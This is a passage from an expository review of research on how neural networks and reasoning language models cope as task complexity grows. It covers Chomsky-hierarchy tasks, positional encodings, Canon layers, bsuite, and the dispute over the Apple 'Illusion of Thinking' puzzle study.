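The recurrent networks mostly followed the hierarchy. If 90% counts as success, the plain RNN solved 4 of the 15 tasks, all of them regular. It solved 7 with a stack and 11 with a tape. The researchers also looked inside the networks and found that the stack network reversed a string the way a programmer would, by pushing symbols onto the stack until the input ended and then taking them off.

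The transformer solved only Bucket Sort, where the order of the input does not matter, and Even Pairs, which depends only on the first and last symbols. On parity, which requires deciding whether the number of 1s is odd, it did little better than guessing.

Tasks higher in the hierarchy are not always harder. The LSTM solved Bucket Sort, which is context-sensitive, but could not reverse strings, which takes only a stack. Sorting a few kinds of symbol only requires counting each kind, which LSTMs can do. The hierarchy also leaves out some sources of difficulty. Even the tape network failed at binary multiplication, because the number of steps grows with the square of the input length. It is therefore better to use the hierarchy to classify tasks by the memory they need, and to use input length as the measure of complexity within each task.

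### Why transformers fail on longer strings

Transformers have particular difficulty with length generalisation, which means handling inputs longer than any in the training data. Attention, the mechanism that lets each symbol draw on the others, ignores their order, so designers attach a positional encoding to each symbol. If training stops at 40 symbols, the network has never received the encoding for position 300. Delétang and colleagues suspected that this caused the failures after finding that activity in the transformer's first layer looked similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for strings of 150.

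*Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation on the same 15 tasks by changing only the positions. For a string of three symbols, the method draws three different numbers between 1 and 2,048 and uses them, in ascending order, as the positions, for example 17, 402 and 1,530. The network therefore receives large positions during training even though its strings are short. The table shows the scores for one kind of encoding, which represents the distance between symbols.

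| Task | Ordinary positions | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing Duplicate | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse String | 58.3 | 95.1 |
| Duplicate String | 51.7 | 75.1 |
| Binary Addition | 54.3 | 64.5 |
| Parity Check | 51.8 | 52.2 |

The earlier failure to reverse strings therefore came largely from the encoding rather than a missing stack. Choosing the range of positions does require knowing roughly how long the test strings will be. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, instead draw the positions from a continuous range and report better results on both commonsense questions and longer inputs.

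Performance on parity barely changed, so the failure must have another cause. The Chomsky hierarchy can't explain it, because parity is already on the lowest level. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, offer a classification that suits transformers better, based on C-RASP, a small programming language. C-RASP programs count the positions that meet some condition, add or subtract the counts, and compare them. For example, a program can check whether a string has more a's than b's by counting both and comparing the counts. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program computes parity, because comparing two counts shows which is larger but not whether either is odd.

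Huang and colleagues also proved that a certain idealised learner generalises to longer inputs on every task with a C-RASP program, once its training inputs are long enough. This learner sees the correct answer for every input up to half the maximum length, and picks a transformer that fits them all and is nearly the simplest by a particular measure. Real training doesn't use complete data or select for exactly that measure of simplicity, so the proof does not cover it. They therefore trained transformers on 17 regular languages, with strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The transformers generalised on the 13 languages for which they had found a C-RASP program and failed on the four for which they had proved that none exists.

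*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) determines exactly which regular languages have C-RASP programs. Languages that look almost alike can differ in this respect. One language consists of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" in any order, and another of "ab" and "aabb", but transformers generalize to longer strings in only one of them. Across 125 languages, whether a language has a C-RASP program predicted transformers' success or failure on strings of up to 500 symbols better than earlier classifications did.

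For each language, Yang and colleagues picked the settings that did best on the longest test strings, and their main results come from the best run. The successes therefore show what transformers can do in favourable conditions. The failures are more informative because they remained despite this selection.

Recurrent architectures can fail on parity too. One way to compute parity is to keep a number s that starts at 1 and changes sign at every 1 in the input:

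sₜ = a(xₜ) sₜ₋₁, with a(0) = 1 and a(1) = −1

Mamba and several related architectures multiply their state s at each step by a value between 0 and 1, so s can shrink but never change sign. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) proves that models with this restriction cannot solve parity, a very simple synthetic task, however much data they are trained on, and it removes the restriction by allowing negative values. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) points out that the multiplier must also depend on the input, so an architecture with negative but fixed multipliers fails as well. Counting modulo 3 requires complex multipliers, which can rotate the state by a third of a circle at each step.

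### Five tasks for five skills

Part 4.1 of Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* (2025) avoids testing length generalisation, on the grounds that it often depends on the random seed and the order of the training data. For each of its five reasoning tasks, the training data includes problems of every size up to a maximum, and the main tests use the largest ones. Each task focuses on one skill.

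| Task | Skill | What the model has to do | Hardest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depo | Reasoning depth | Follow a chain of links for k steps | 375 links with 8 steps, or 125 links with 16 |
| Brevo | Reasoning breadth | List everything that an item depends on, in a valid order | 110 items |
| Capo | Knowledge capacity | Memorise invented biographies after 100 exposures to each | 2 million biographies |
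| Mano | Knowledge manipulation | Do nested arithmetic modulo 23 | 16 operations |
| Lano | Language structure | Write sentences that obey a hidden grammar | About 1,000 symbols |

A small Depo problem might contain these five links, in random order:

B → E, A → D, C → A, D → B, E → C

The question might be where three steps from A lead. The links go from A to D, from D to B and from B to E, so the answer is E. The model has to answer at once, without writing down D and B first. Writing them down would turn the problem into three easy look-ups, and Allen-Zhu wants to measure what the network can work out internally.

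The difficulty depends on N, the largest number of links, and K, the largest number of steps. In the first version of the task, Depo1, each name takes one or two tokens, K is 8, and N is 225, 300 or 375. In Depo2, each name takes five to seven tokens, K is 16, and N is 75, 100 or 125. Training questions use every number of steps from 1 to K equally often, so the model can learn short chains before long ones. The tests use N links and either K or K/2 steps. Allen-Zhu also used K = 4 for weaker models. Changing K changes both the test and the training data, because four-step questions make up a quarter of the training questions when K is 4 and a sixteenth when K is 16.

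Mano tests knowledge stored in the weights. The expression "+ × 5 7 − 3 9" stands for (5 × 7) + (3 − 9), which is 29, or 6 modulo 23. The prompt does not contain the tables for arithmetic modulo 23, so the model must have learned them in training. A Brevo problem may have several valid orders, and the model has to plan one before it writes the first item. Lano's sentences use only the symbols 1, 2 and 3, and no short stretch of a sentence reveals its structure. A program checks each sentence the model writes by searching for a way to derive the whole sentence from the grammar.

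Allen-Zhu compared transformers with three linear models called GLA, Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet (GDN). A transformer compares every pair of tokens, while a linear model compresses what it has read into a state of fixed size, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. At each size, the models had similar parameter counts and trained on identical data for the same number of steps. Most comparisons cover three difficulty settings and four model sizes because single results were unreliable. On Mano, for example, smaller models sometimes beat larger ones even when Allen-Zhu took the best of eight runs.

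### Canon layers

In the first comparison, GLA did worst overall, while Mamba2 did well on knowledge but less well on reasoning. The comparison was unfair because Mamba2 and GDN contain a small convolution that mixes each token's representation with those just before it, and the transformers and the basic version of GLA had none. When Allen-Zhu removed the convolution from Mamba2, its performance fell to GLA's level, so most of its lead had come from the convolution rather than the state-space design it is known for.

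To make the comparison fair, Allen-Zhu gave every architecture a similar component, called a Canon layer. If hₜ is the list of numbers that represents token t at some point in the network, the layer replaces it with

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

The symbol ⊙ means that each number in a list has its own weight. Suppose one of these numbers is 3 for the current token, 4 for the token before it and 1 for the token before that. With weights w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.25 and the others zero, the new value is 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 5.25. The layers can go before or inside the attention block, and before or inside the block that follows it. Using all four places increases a small transformer's parameter count by about 0.5%.

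Suppose a text contains "Anna 1974" and later "Anna" again, and the model should predict 1974. In these models a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the first "Anna" contains no information about the year. A transformer normally solves this with two attention layers. One copies "Anna" into the representation of "1974", and the other uses that copy to find the year. A Canon layer can do the copying, so one attention layer is enough. In a test of copying 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer needed representations of at least 128 numbers. With a Canon layer it needed 16, the same as a two-layer transformer.

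The gains on Depo are too large to come only from saving one layer. With K = 8, an ordinary transformer scored close to zero on four-step questions, while one with Canon layers got more than half of the eight-step questions right. With K = 16, the ordinary transformer failed completely and the one with Canon layers reached high accuracy on 16 steps. The gains on Brevo were smaller, with accuracy on its hardest setting rising from 12% to 26% for the smallest transformer and from 53% to 65% for the largest. Transformers without positional encodings scored close to zero on all of the tasks until Allen-Zhu added Canon layers, which made them about as accurate as those with encodings.

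Allen-Zhu attributes most of the gain to faster learning. The models learn one-step questions first, then two-step questions, and so on, and Canon layers may help each stage correct the features it depends on. This explanation is supported by the finding that Canon layers in the first block alone gave only a small part of the benefit. It is also supported by some runs in which Canon layers made no difference to how quickly the model learned one-step questions but helped greatly with longer chains. Allen-Zhu expects that an ordinary transformer could reach similar accuracy on Depo with unlimited training, and describes all the differences between architectures as differences in learning speed.

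With Canon layers in every architecture, the linear models stored about 40% more knowledge per parameter than the transformers on Capo, while the transformers reasoned two to four times as deeply on Depo. The transformers handled 8 steps in Depo1 and 16 in Depo2, while the linear models gave useful results only when K was 4. The depth ratios are rough because Allen-Zhu did not try values of K between 4 and 8 in Depo1 or between 4 and 16 in Depo2. On Brevo, GDN did at least as well as the transformers. No architecture was best at everything, so an average score would have hidden the trade-off.

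Allen-Zhu attributes the linear models' failures on Depo to small errors in storing and retrieving the links, since these models struggled to reach 99% accuracy even on one or two steps. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, four steps would succeed 81% of the time and 16 steps only 44%. The models did not run out of memory, since a Depo2 problem with 75 links contains fewer than 1,700 bits of information and the state of a 12-layer Mamba2 has about 1.2 million numbers.

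### Why ordinary benchmarks hide these gaps

Ordinary benchmarks mix many skills. Suppose that 1% of the questions require a long chain of reasoning, that one model gets 90% of these right and another gets 5%, and that the models do equally well on everything else. Their total scores then differ by

0.01 × (90 − 5) = 0.85 percentage points

On a test of 1,000 questions, the whole difference comes from about eight or nine answers.

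Random variation between training runs can easily be larger than such a difference. Allen-Zhu trained a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters eight times on 100 billion tokens of real text, changing only the random seed. The scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and by 3 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They varied by 8 or 9 points on some tests of finding information in a text. The variations were still large when the order of the data stayed fixed and only the initial weights changed. If repeated runs of each model had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, researchers would need about 25 runs of each before a difference of 0.85 points was twice its standard error. Few research groups could afford that for models of this size.

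A benchmark also cannot compare architectures on a skill that none of the models has learned yet. Allen-Zhu gave the models trained on real text the birth years of three people, followed by three statements that each described another person as born in the same year as one of them. The models then had to give the birth year of one of these other people. All the architectures scored between 30% and 36%, close to the 33% expected from picking one of the three years at random. Because none of them could manage two steps of reasoning, the test could not show differences in their reasoning depth.

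Average loss similarly hides differences in when a model learns each token. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens of text through more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Most of the improvement on a token came in one short stretch of training, but at different times for different tokens, so the average fell smoothly. A model could therefore acquire a skill suddenly with no visible change in its average loss, if the skill affects few tokens.

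In the tests on real text, transformers with standard positional encodings scored about the same with and without Canon layers. The advantage that Canon layers gave them on Depo may be real but hidden by benchmark noise at this scale, or it may matter little for ordinary text. The clearer effects did carry over. Canon layers improved GLA and the transformers without positional encodings, and removing Mamba2's convolution again reduced it to the level of GLA. Allen-Zhu turns to larger training runs, which offer a better test, in Part 4.2.

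### Exploration on a growing grid

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, has a similar suite called bsuite. Its experiments, presented in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), are designed to show how an agent's performance changes as a problem grows. In Deep Sea, one of these experiments, the agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. Each move to the right gives a reward of −0.01/N. If the agent goes right every time, it also receives a reward of 1, for a total of 0.99. Any other path gives a total of zero or slightly less.

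The small penalties teach the agent to go left, away from the reward. On a grid of size N, an agent that moves at random finds the reward with probability 2⁻ᴺ. For size 10 that is about 1 in 1,000, so the agent would succeed about ten times in the 10,000 attempts the experiment allows. The chance falls to about 1 in a million for size 20 and 1 in a quadrillion for size 50. The agent also can't succeed by learning to press the same button every time, because the button that moves it right varies from square to square.

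Osband and colleagues compared three well-known learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and Bootstrapped DQN, on grids of size 10 to 50. Bootstrapped DQN keeps several estimates of how good each action is and follows one of them for a whole attempt, so it can try out a long plan consistently. Only Bootstrapped DQN's learning time grew slowly enough for it to cope with large grids. On a single small grid, the other algorithms might have looked adequate by luck.

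*Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (2020) also tested Bootstrapped DQN on a slightly modified version of Deep Sea with added randomness, where it did much worse than on the original. Of the methods tested, only the new one the paper introduced came close to the optimum on both versions. The original experiment therefore did not show that Bootstrapped DQN explores well in general.

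Another bsuite experiment shows how easily a training setting can be mistaken for a limit of the architecture. The agent sees a signal at the start and has to act on it N steps later. A2C with a recurrent network did well at delays of up to 30 steps, but did no better than guessing beyond that. Osband and colleagues explained the sharp break by their training procedure, which backpropagated gradients through only 30 steps.

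### Choice of tasks, tuning and what training can find

The ranking of architectures depends heavily on the tasks. The transformer solved the fewest tasks in the study by Delétang and colleagues, but it was among the best of the seven architectures that *CogScale* (Bendi-Ouis, de Coudenhove and Hinaut, 2026) compared on 14 tasks such as copying, sorting and matching brackets. When the difficulty of copying rose from small to medium, the LSTM's error rose from 0.57 to 0.84, while transformers still made few errors or none. Besides using different tasks, Delétang and colleagues tested on strings up to 12 times as long as those in training, which is especially hard for transformers.

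Bendi-Ouis and colleagues recommend running CogScale before training a large model, and argue that scaling up an architecture that fails basic tasks is futile. But the transformer failed 13 of the 15 tasks that Delétang and colleagues tested, and it still became the standard architecture for language models. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) also finds that RNNs and LSTMs often beat transformers on artificial languages, and leaves open why transformers do so much better on natural ones. Failure on a synthetic task therefore counts against an architecture only if the architecture's intended use requires the same skill.

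Tuning is another source of doubt, because some of the scores in CogScale are the best of 150 runs, from 10 seeds, five learning rates and three model sizes. A method that succeeded in only 2% of its runs would still have a 95% chance of at least one success in 150. The echo state network, which has a fixed random core, needs a different kind of tuning, and the researchers searched through thousands of settings for it. The medium difficulty level also increases the sequence length, vocabulary size and number of training examples at once, so a change in the ranking has several possible explanations.

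Default values in third-party code can affect a comparison between architectures. In spring 2025, the developers of the GLA software that Allen-Zhu used temporarily reduced the default scale of the model's initial weights from 0.02 to 0.006. Allen-Zhu found that this made the model worse and restored the old value. A comparison run with the new default would have underestimated GLA.

Some failures come from training alone, even though the architecture can express the solution. In CogScale, the GRU's average error on the easier version of an addition task rose from 0.36 with 10,000 parameters to 0.55 with 100,000, although a larger GRU can represent anything that a smaller one can. In a more extreme example from Allen-Zhu, a researcher takes a model that has learned to follow chains of k − 1 links, freezes its weights, and trains new layers on top to follow k links. The enlarged network could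 express the solution, but the training fails completely. Allen-Zhu attributes this to the frozen layers, which were never trained to keep details that only the extra step requires.

For Mamba on parity, the proof rules out any solution that works for strings of every length, so better training would not help. The transformer's failure on parity involves both what the model can represent and which solutions training finds. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes that transformers can in principle represent tasks outside a version of C-RASP that includes positions, but longer inputs then require a larger model or larger weights. If training tends to find simpler solutions, those solutions will work on short strings and fail on long ones.

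A score near 50% does not distinguish between these cases, and Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that some weights might solve a task on which their training failed. When such weights can be constructed mathematically, researchers could start training from them, as in the test suggested earlier for BatchTopK autoencoders.

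## Raising complexity for finished language models

A sweep over a finished language model measures what the model has learned to do. That depends partly on its architecture, but also on training data that the researchers mostly haven't seen.

Finished language models also make it harder to say which problems are complex. A puzzle that takes 255 moves is usually more work for a search program than one that takes 11, but a language model may do better on the longer puzzle if its training data contained many worked examples of it. A researcher can add pieces to a puzzle and keep the rules fixed, but larger versions are probably also rarer in the training data, so a test that appears to vary only size would also vary familiarity.

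The result also depends on the length limit for the model's answer, how much the model reasons before answering, and whether it is allowed to run programs. All of these came up in a dispute that began in June 2025.

### Four puzzles and a collapse

Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In the Apple study *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how far this helps by giving such models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the basic rules.

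Results on AIME, an American mathematics competition, gave reason to distrust the usual mathematics tests. People did better in 2025 than in 2024, but the models did worse. The models may have seen some of the 2024 questions in training.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
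| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line by sliding or jumping forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Restack n blocks in a given order | Roughly proportional to n |

Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 answers per model at each setting, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per answer. A simulator replayed the moves, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Two of the reasoning models had close counterparts without the long chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs with or without it, and DeepSeek-R1 shares its base with DeepSeek-V3. For these pairs, they also compared results at equal total token use, so the standard model could make several attempts for each long answer from the reasoning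 model. A puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right.

The results fell into three regimes. On easy puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On hard puzzles, both kinds' accuracy dropped to zero.

The reasoning models also wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse the chains became shorter, with most of the token limit unused. This drop was largest for OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales.

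Other results are hard to explain by puzzle size alone. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. It solved almost every 5-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, yet failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. They concluded that nobody can rank puzzles by how hard they are for a language model without knowing its training data. They mainly compared sizes within each puzzle.

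Even within River Crossing, the size setting changed both the number of pairs and the capacity of the boat, which held two people when there were two or three pairs and three people when there were more.

### Output limits, impossible puzzles and a short program

Lawsen (2025) replied on 10 June with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus had largely written. Lawsen first objected that the models stopped because the answers were long. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. A simulator would mark such an answer wrong even if the model could have continued correctly.

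Lawsen estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. At that rate, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, so 12 is the largest size that fits. Most of the models had collapsed before 9 disks. The moves for 8 disks take only about 2,600 tokens, so even ten complete drafts in the chain of thought would have left room for the answer. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests models misjudge how much they can write and stop too early. That could be true of some answers, but the token limit can't explain the collapse at 8 disks.

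The second objection was right, because River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. The original experiments included such puzzles, so a model that correctly called them impossible would have scored zero on them. The researchers had not checked that every puzzle had a solution. A short search program would have found the problem, since six pairs and a boat can be arranged on two banks in only 2¹³ = 8,192 ways.

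Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 mostly succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm figures. The program is a textbook exercise, and a model can write it without carrying out any of the moves. The same few lines work for 3 disks or 30, so adding disks no longer makes the task harder. This version tests whether a model knows the method, while the original also tests whether it can follow the method for hundreds of moves.

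Lawsen's last objection was to using solution length as a measure of difficulty. Each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule, while Blocks World offers many choices at every step. The Blocks World prompt that Lawsen quotes also asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any solution, although the simulator accepted longer ones too.

### The revised study and a replication

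Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper in November 2025. They dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and defended the rest.

Their best evidence against the output-length explanation is that the first mistakes occur early. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with 10 disks around move 100 of 1,023. On River Crossing, they replied that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

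They also tested whether random sampling caused the failures. Language models normally draw each token at random from a probability distribution, and an unlucky draw becomes more likely over a long answer. When DeepSeek-R1 was set to always pick the most probable token, its accuracy on Hanoi collapsed slightly earlier, with zero accuracy at 8 disks compared with 18.2% under normal sampling. This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause, but mistakes may still accumulate because the most probable token can also be wrong.

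In another experiment, the researchers put an algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt, and the models collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. The revision reports this for both Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and argues that the models struggle even to carry out prescribed steps. That is a fair description for Hanoi, but the Checker Jumping algorithm tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search. A fairer test would have given the models a rule that determines each move.

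Shojaee and colleagues compared testing models without letting them run programs to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see their working. This is a good reason to forbid tools when testing what a model can work out by itself, but the scores then provide little evidence about how a system with tools would perform.

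Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each setting 10 times. To avoid long answers in Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position reached so far. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. This is strong evidence that output length is not the whole explanation, at least for this model.

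They also saw the drop in effort. Because a trial that fails early uses few tokens in total, they measured tokens per request, which also fell once the puzzle was too large. But when two copies of the model took turns, token use stayed high even as the pair failed. The pair began to struggle at 4 disks and often moved back and forth without making progress. A model can therefore fail without reducing its effort, and the drop may depend on how researchers set up the task.

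The River Crossing results changed far more. When the test included only solvable puzzles, Gemini handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, the size at which the Apple study's models had collapsed with three pairs. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three.

A boat for four makes the puzzle easy, because it can carry two complete pairs. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, repeating until everyone is over, so no actor is ever separated from their agent. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, but the model only has to find the pattern and keep count. The puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three has a much shorter solution but leaves far less room for error. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare this case to a phase transition, with easier puzzles on both sides, but with a boat for three, no puzzle beyond five pairs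 is solvable.

Keeping track of the disks for the models did not make them better at Hanoi. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 play through a program that made one move at a time, blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. The models failed at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They often looped, and at 8 disks they repeated an earlier continuation about 40% of the time. Su and colleagues suggest that a model writing the whole solution at once can reproduce a memorised sequence, which is harder when it decides move by move. They ran each setting only once, so the exact sizes at which the models failed are uncertain.

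### How rare mistakes produce a sudden collapse

Suppose a model gets every move right with probability 99.9%, whatever happened before. Its chance of solving Hanoi with n disks is

P = 0.999^(2ⁿ − 1)

This gives an accuracy of 77% for 8 disks, 36% for 10 and 2% for 12. Accuracy appears to drop suddenly when plotted against the number of disks because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, but the model is exactly as reliable on each move with 12 disks as with 8. The same results would show a smooth exponential decline if plotted against the number of moves.

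A sudden drop therefore doesn't prove that a model has switched from reasoning to guessing or reached a special limit. To learn more, researchers have to check whether a constant error rate fits the results.

A constant error rate per move doesn't fit the Apple study well. Claude solved nearly all the 5-disk puzzles. If "nearly all" means 95%, a constant error rate predicts 66% success with 8 disks, but Claude failed at that size. An error rate of 2% per move would explain why mistakes with 8 disks typically appear within the first 50 moves, but the model would then solve only 53% of the 5-disk puzzles. Its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew, either because the positions were harder or because something changed during a long answer.

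In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied the second possibility with a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 40 and "chair" is −15, the correct totals after "apple" and then "chair" are 40 and 25.

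With a constant step accuracy p, the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At a success rate of s = 50% for the whole task, a model with a step accuracy of 99% can handle 69 steps, compared with 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. A small improvement that is hard to detect in a test of single steps can therefore let a model complete a task ten times as long with the same success rate.

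Sinha and colleagues tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without allowing a chain of thought. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. The researchers counted a turn as correct whenever the model added the right number to its previous total, so an earlier wrong total did not by itself make later turns wrong.

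To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, so length alone could not explain the result. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect after 100 turns of correct history, but they too did worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of error-filled text contains more errors.

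Reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their chains of thought did not refer back to those answers. Removing the earlier turns from the prompt helped the other models.

Sinha and colleagues argue that the models in the Apple study had the plan but failed to carry it out, which fits the finding that putting an algorithm in the prompt did not help. Self-conditioning is a less certain explanation of the collapse, because it also occurred in reasoning models. However, the Qwen3 result may not apply here, because a reasoning model writes its final list of moves without a fresh chain of thought before each one. Researchers could test this by planting a wrong but legal move early in a Tower of Hanoi answer and measuring the accuracy of the moves that follow.

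The researchers also tested how many numbers a model could add in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. This limit is related to their difficulty in combining two facts without writing down the first. With a chain of thought, DeepSeek-R1 could add more than 100. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

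If the error rate were constant, GPT-5's result would imply a step accuracy of about 99.99% and Claude's about 99.95%. That gap produces a fivefold difference in length, but a test of single steps would almost certainly miss it. The task is simpler than a puzzle like Hanoi because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, while Hanoi moves have to follow one another. Sinha and colleagues regard success on the addition task as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks.

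### Nine puzzles in 2026

The 2025 thresholds were measured on models that their developers have since replaced. Sweeps published in 2026 include newer models, up to GPT-5.2, which is also no longer current.

The broadest study, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), tests six models on Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing, Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and four other kinds of puzzle, each at five or six levels of difficulty. The average pass rate fell most steeply between levels 3 and 4, but the models differed widely. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of its tests and Gemini 3 Pro Preview more than 70%, while almost half of Kimi K2 Thinking's answers were incomplete or unreadable. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to level 6, and DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve a level 6 Rubik's Cube.

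Utsho and colleagues propose a test for real reasoning. If a model follows an algorithm, its accuracy should decline gradually, and if it relies on learned patterns, its accuracy should collapse. The test doesn't work because, as the Hanoi calculation shows, accuracy would also collapse for a model that follows the right algorithm but makes one mistake in a thousand moves. The paper gives the formula for compounding errors but doesn't take it into account when interpreting the results.

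The results are also hard to check. The paper describes the levels in general terms, such as "small search space", without stating how many disks or checkers each level has or how many trials each score is based on. The program that checks Checker Jumping answers also contains a mistake. A piece may jump only over a piece of the other colour, but the published procedure checks only that the square in between is occupied. It would accept a red piece jumping over another red piece, so some solutions marked correct could be illegal. The finding that these models do worse at higher levels is credible, but the exact thresholds deserve little weight.

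### Is there a ceiling on the number of steps?

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) make the stronger claim that the transformer architecture limits how many exact steps a model can track. In their main test, a model rearranges 8, 12 or 16 items by swapping neighbours, and a puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. They tested each of 12 models on 5,000 puzzles per condition. Accuracy fell below 50% at a depth between 19 and 31, depending on the model. Of the puzzles deeper than 20, the models solved 17–42% on their own and 76–94% when they could call an exact solver.

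For GPT-4o, accuracy was 78% at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and below 10% beyond depth 50. A constant error rate that gives 78% at depth 10 would give 47% at depth 30 and 29% at depth 50. Guo and colleagues therefore fit an error rate that rises with each step. For GPT-4o it is

ε(d) = 0.02 + 0.001d

or 2.1% at the first step and 5% at the thirtieth. The chance of a run without errors is then roughly exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²), which falls to 50% at about 22 steps.

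The rise agrees with what Sinha and colleagues found, but here it may have another cause. The number of neighbour swaps needed to sort a row equals the number of pairs in the wrong order. Eight items form only 28 pairs, so every puzzle deeper than 28 swaps has 12 or 16 items. The deepest puzzles on a curve that pools all three sizes therefore have more items as well as more steps. Curves for 16 items alone would separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more items.

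Guo and colleagues give three main reasons to blame the architecture. The first is a mathematical bound on how much information attention can carry, though they acknowledge that the bound is far too high to explain the failures. With assumed figures for GPT-4o, it allows more than 18,000 bits, while the arrangement of 16 items takes about 44. They also suggest that attention spreads out as the text grows, so each step retrieves the current state less reliably. They estimate that the measured spread explains only about 11% of the rise in errors.

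For their second argument, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 solutions of the ideal length, which raised its accuracy on deep puzzles by only 0.9 percentage points. They argue that the gain should have been larger if the model had merely preferred the wrong length of reasoning. But they tested only one small model with 5,000 examples, so the small gain could reflect a limit of the architecture, a shortage of data or unsuitable training. Guo and colleagues list this as a limitation.

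Third, across four models with published designs, the depth at which accuracy reaches 50% grows roughly with the square root of the network's width. Two of the four have the same width and the same result, so the curve rests on three distinct points. A formula based on the number of parameters fits at least as well.

The reasoning models are the clearest evidence against a fixed ceiling. The highest value was 31, for o3-mini, while the larger o3 reached 29. Guo and colleagues attribute this to how o3-mini reasons, so the limit must depend on training as well as on the network. They ran the reasoning models at medium effort and describe the results as lower bounds. Encouraging longer reasoning in the prompt raised accuracy by about one percentage point, but that is not the same as running a model at a higher effort setting.

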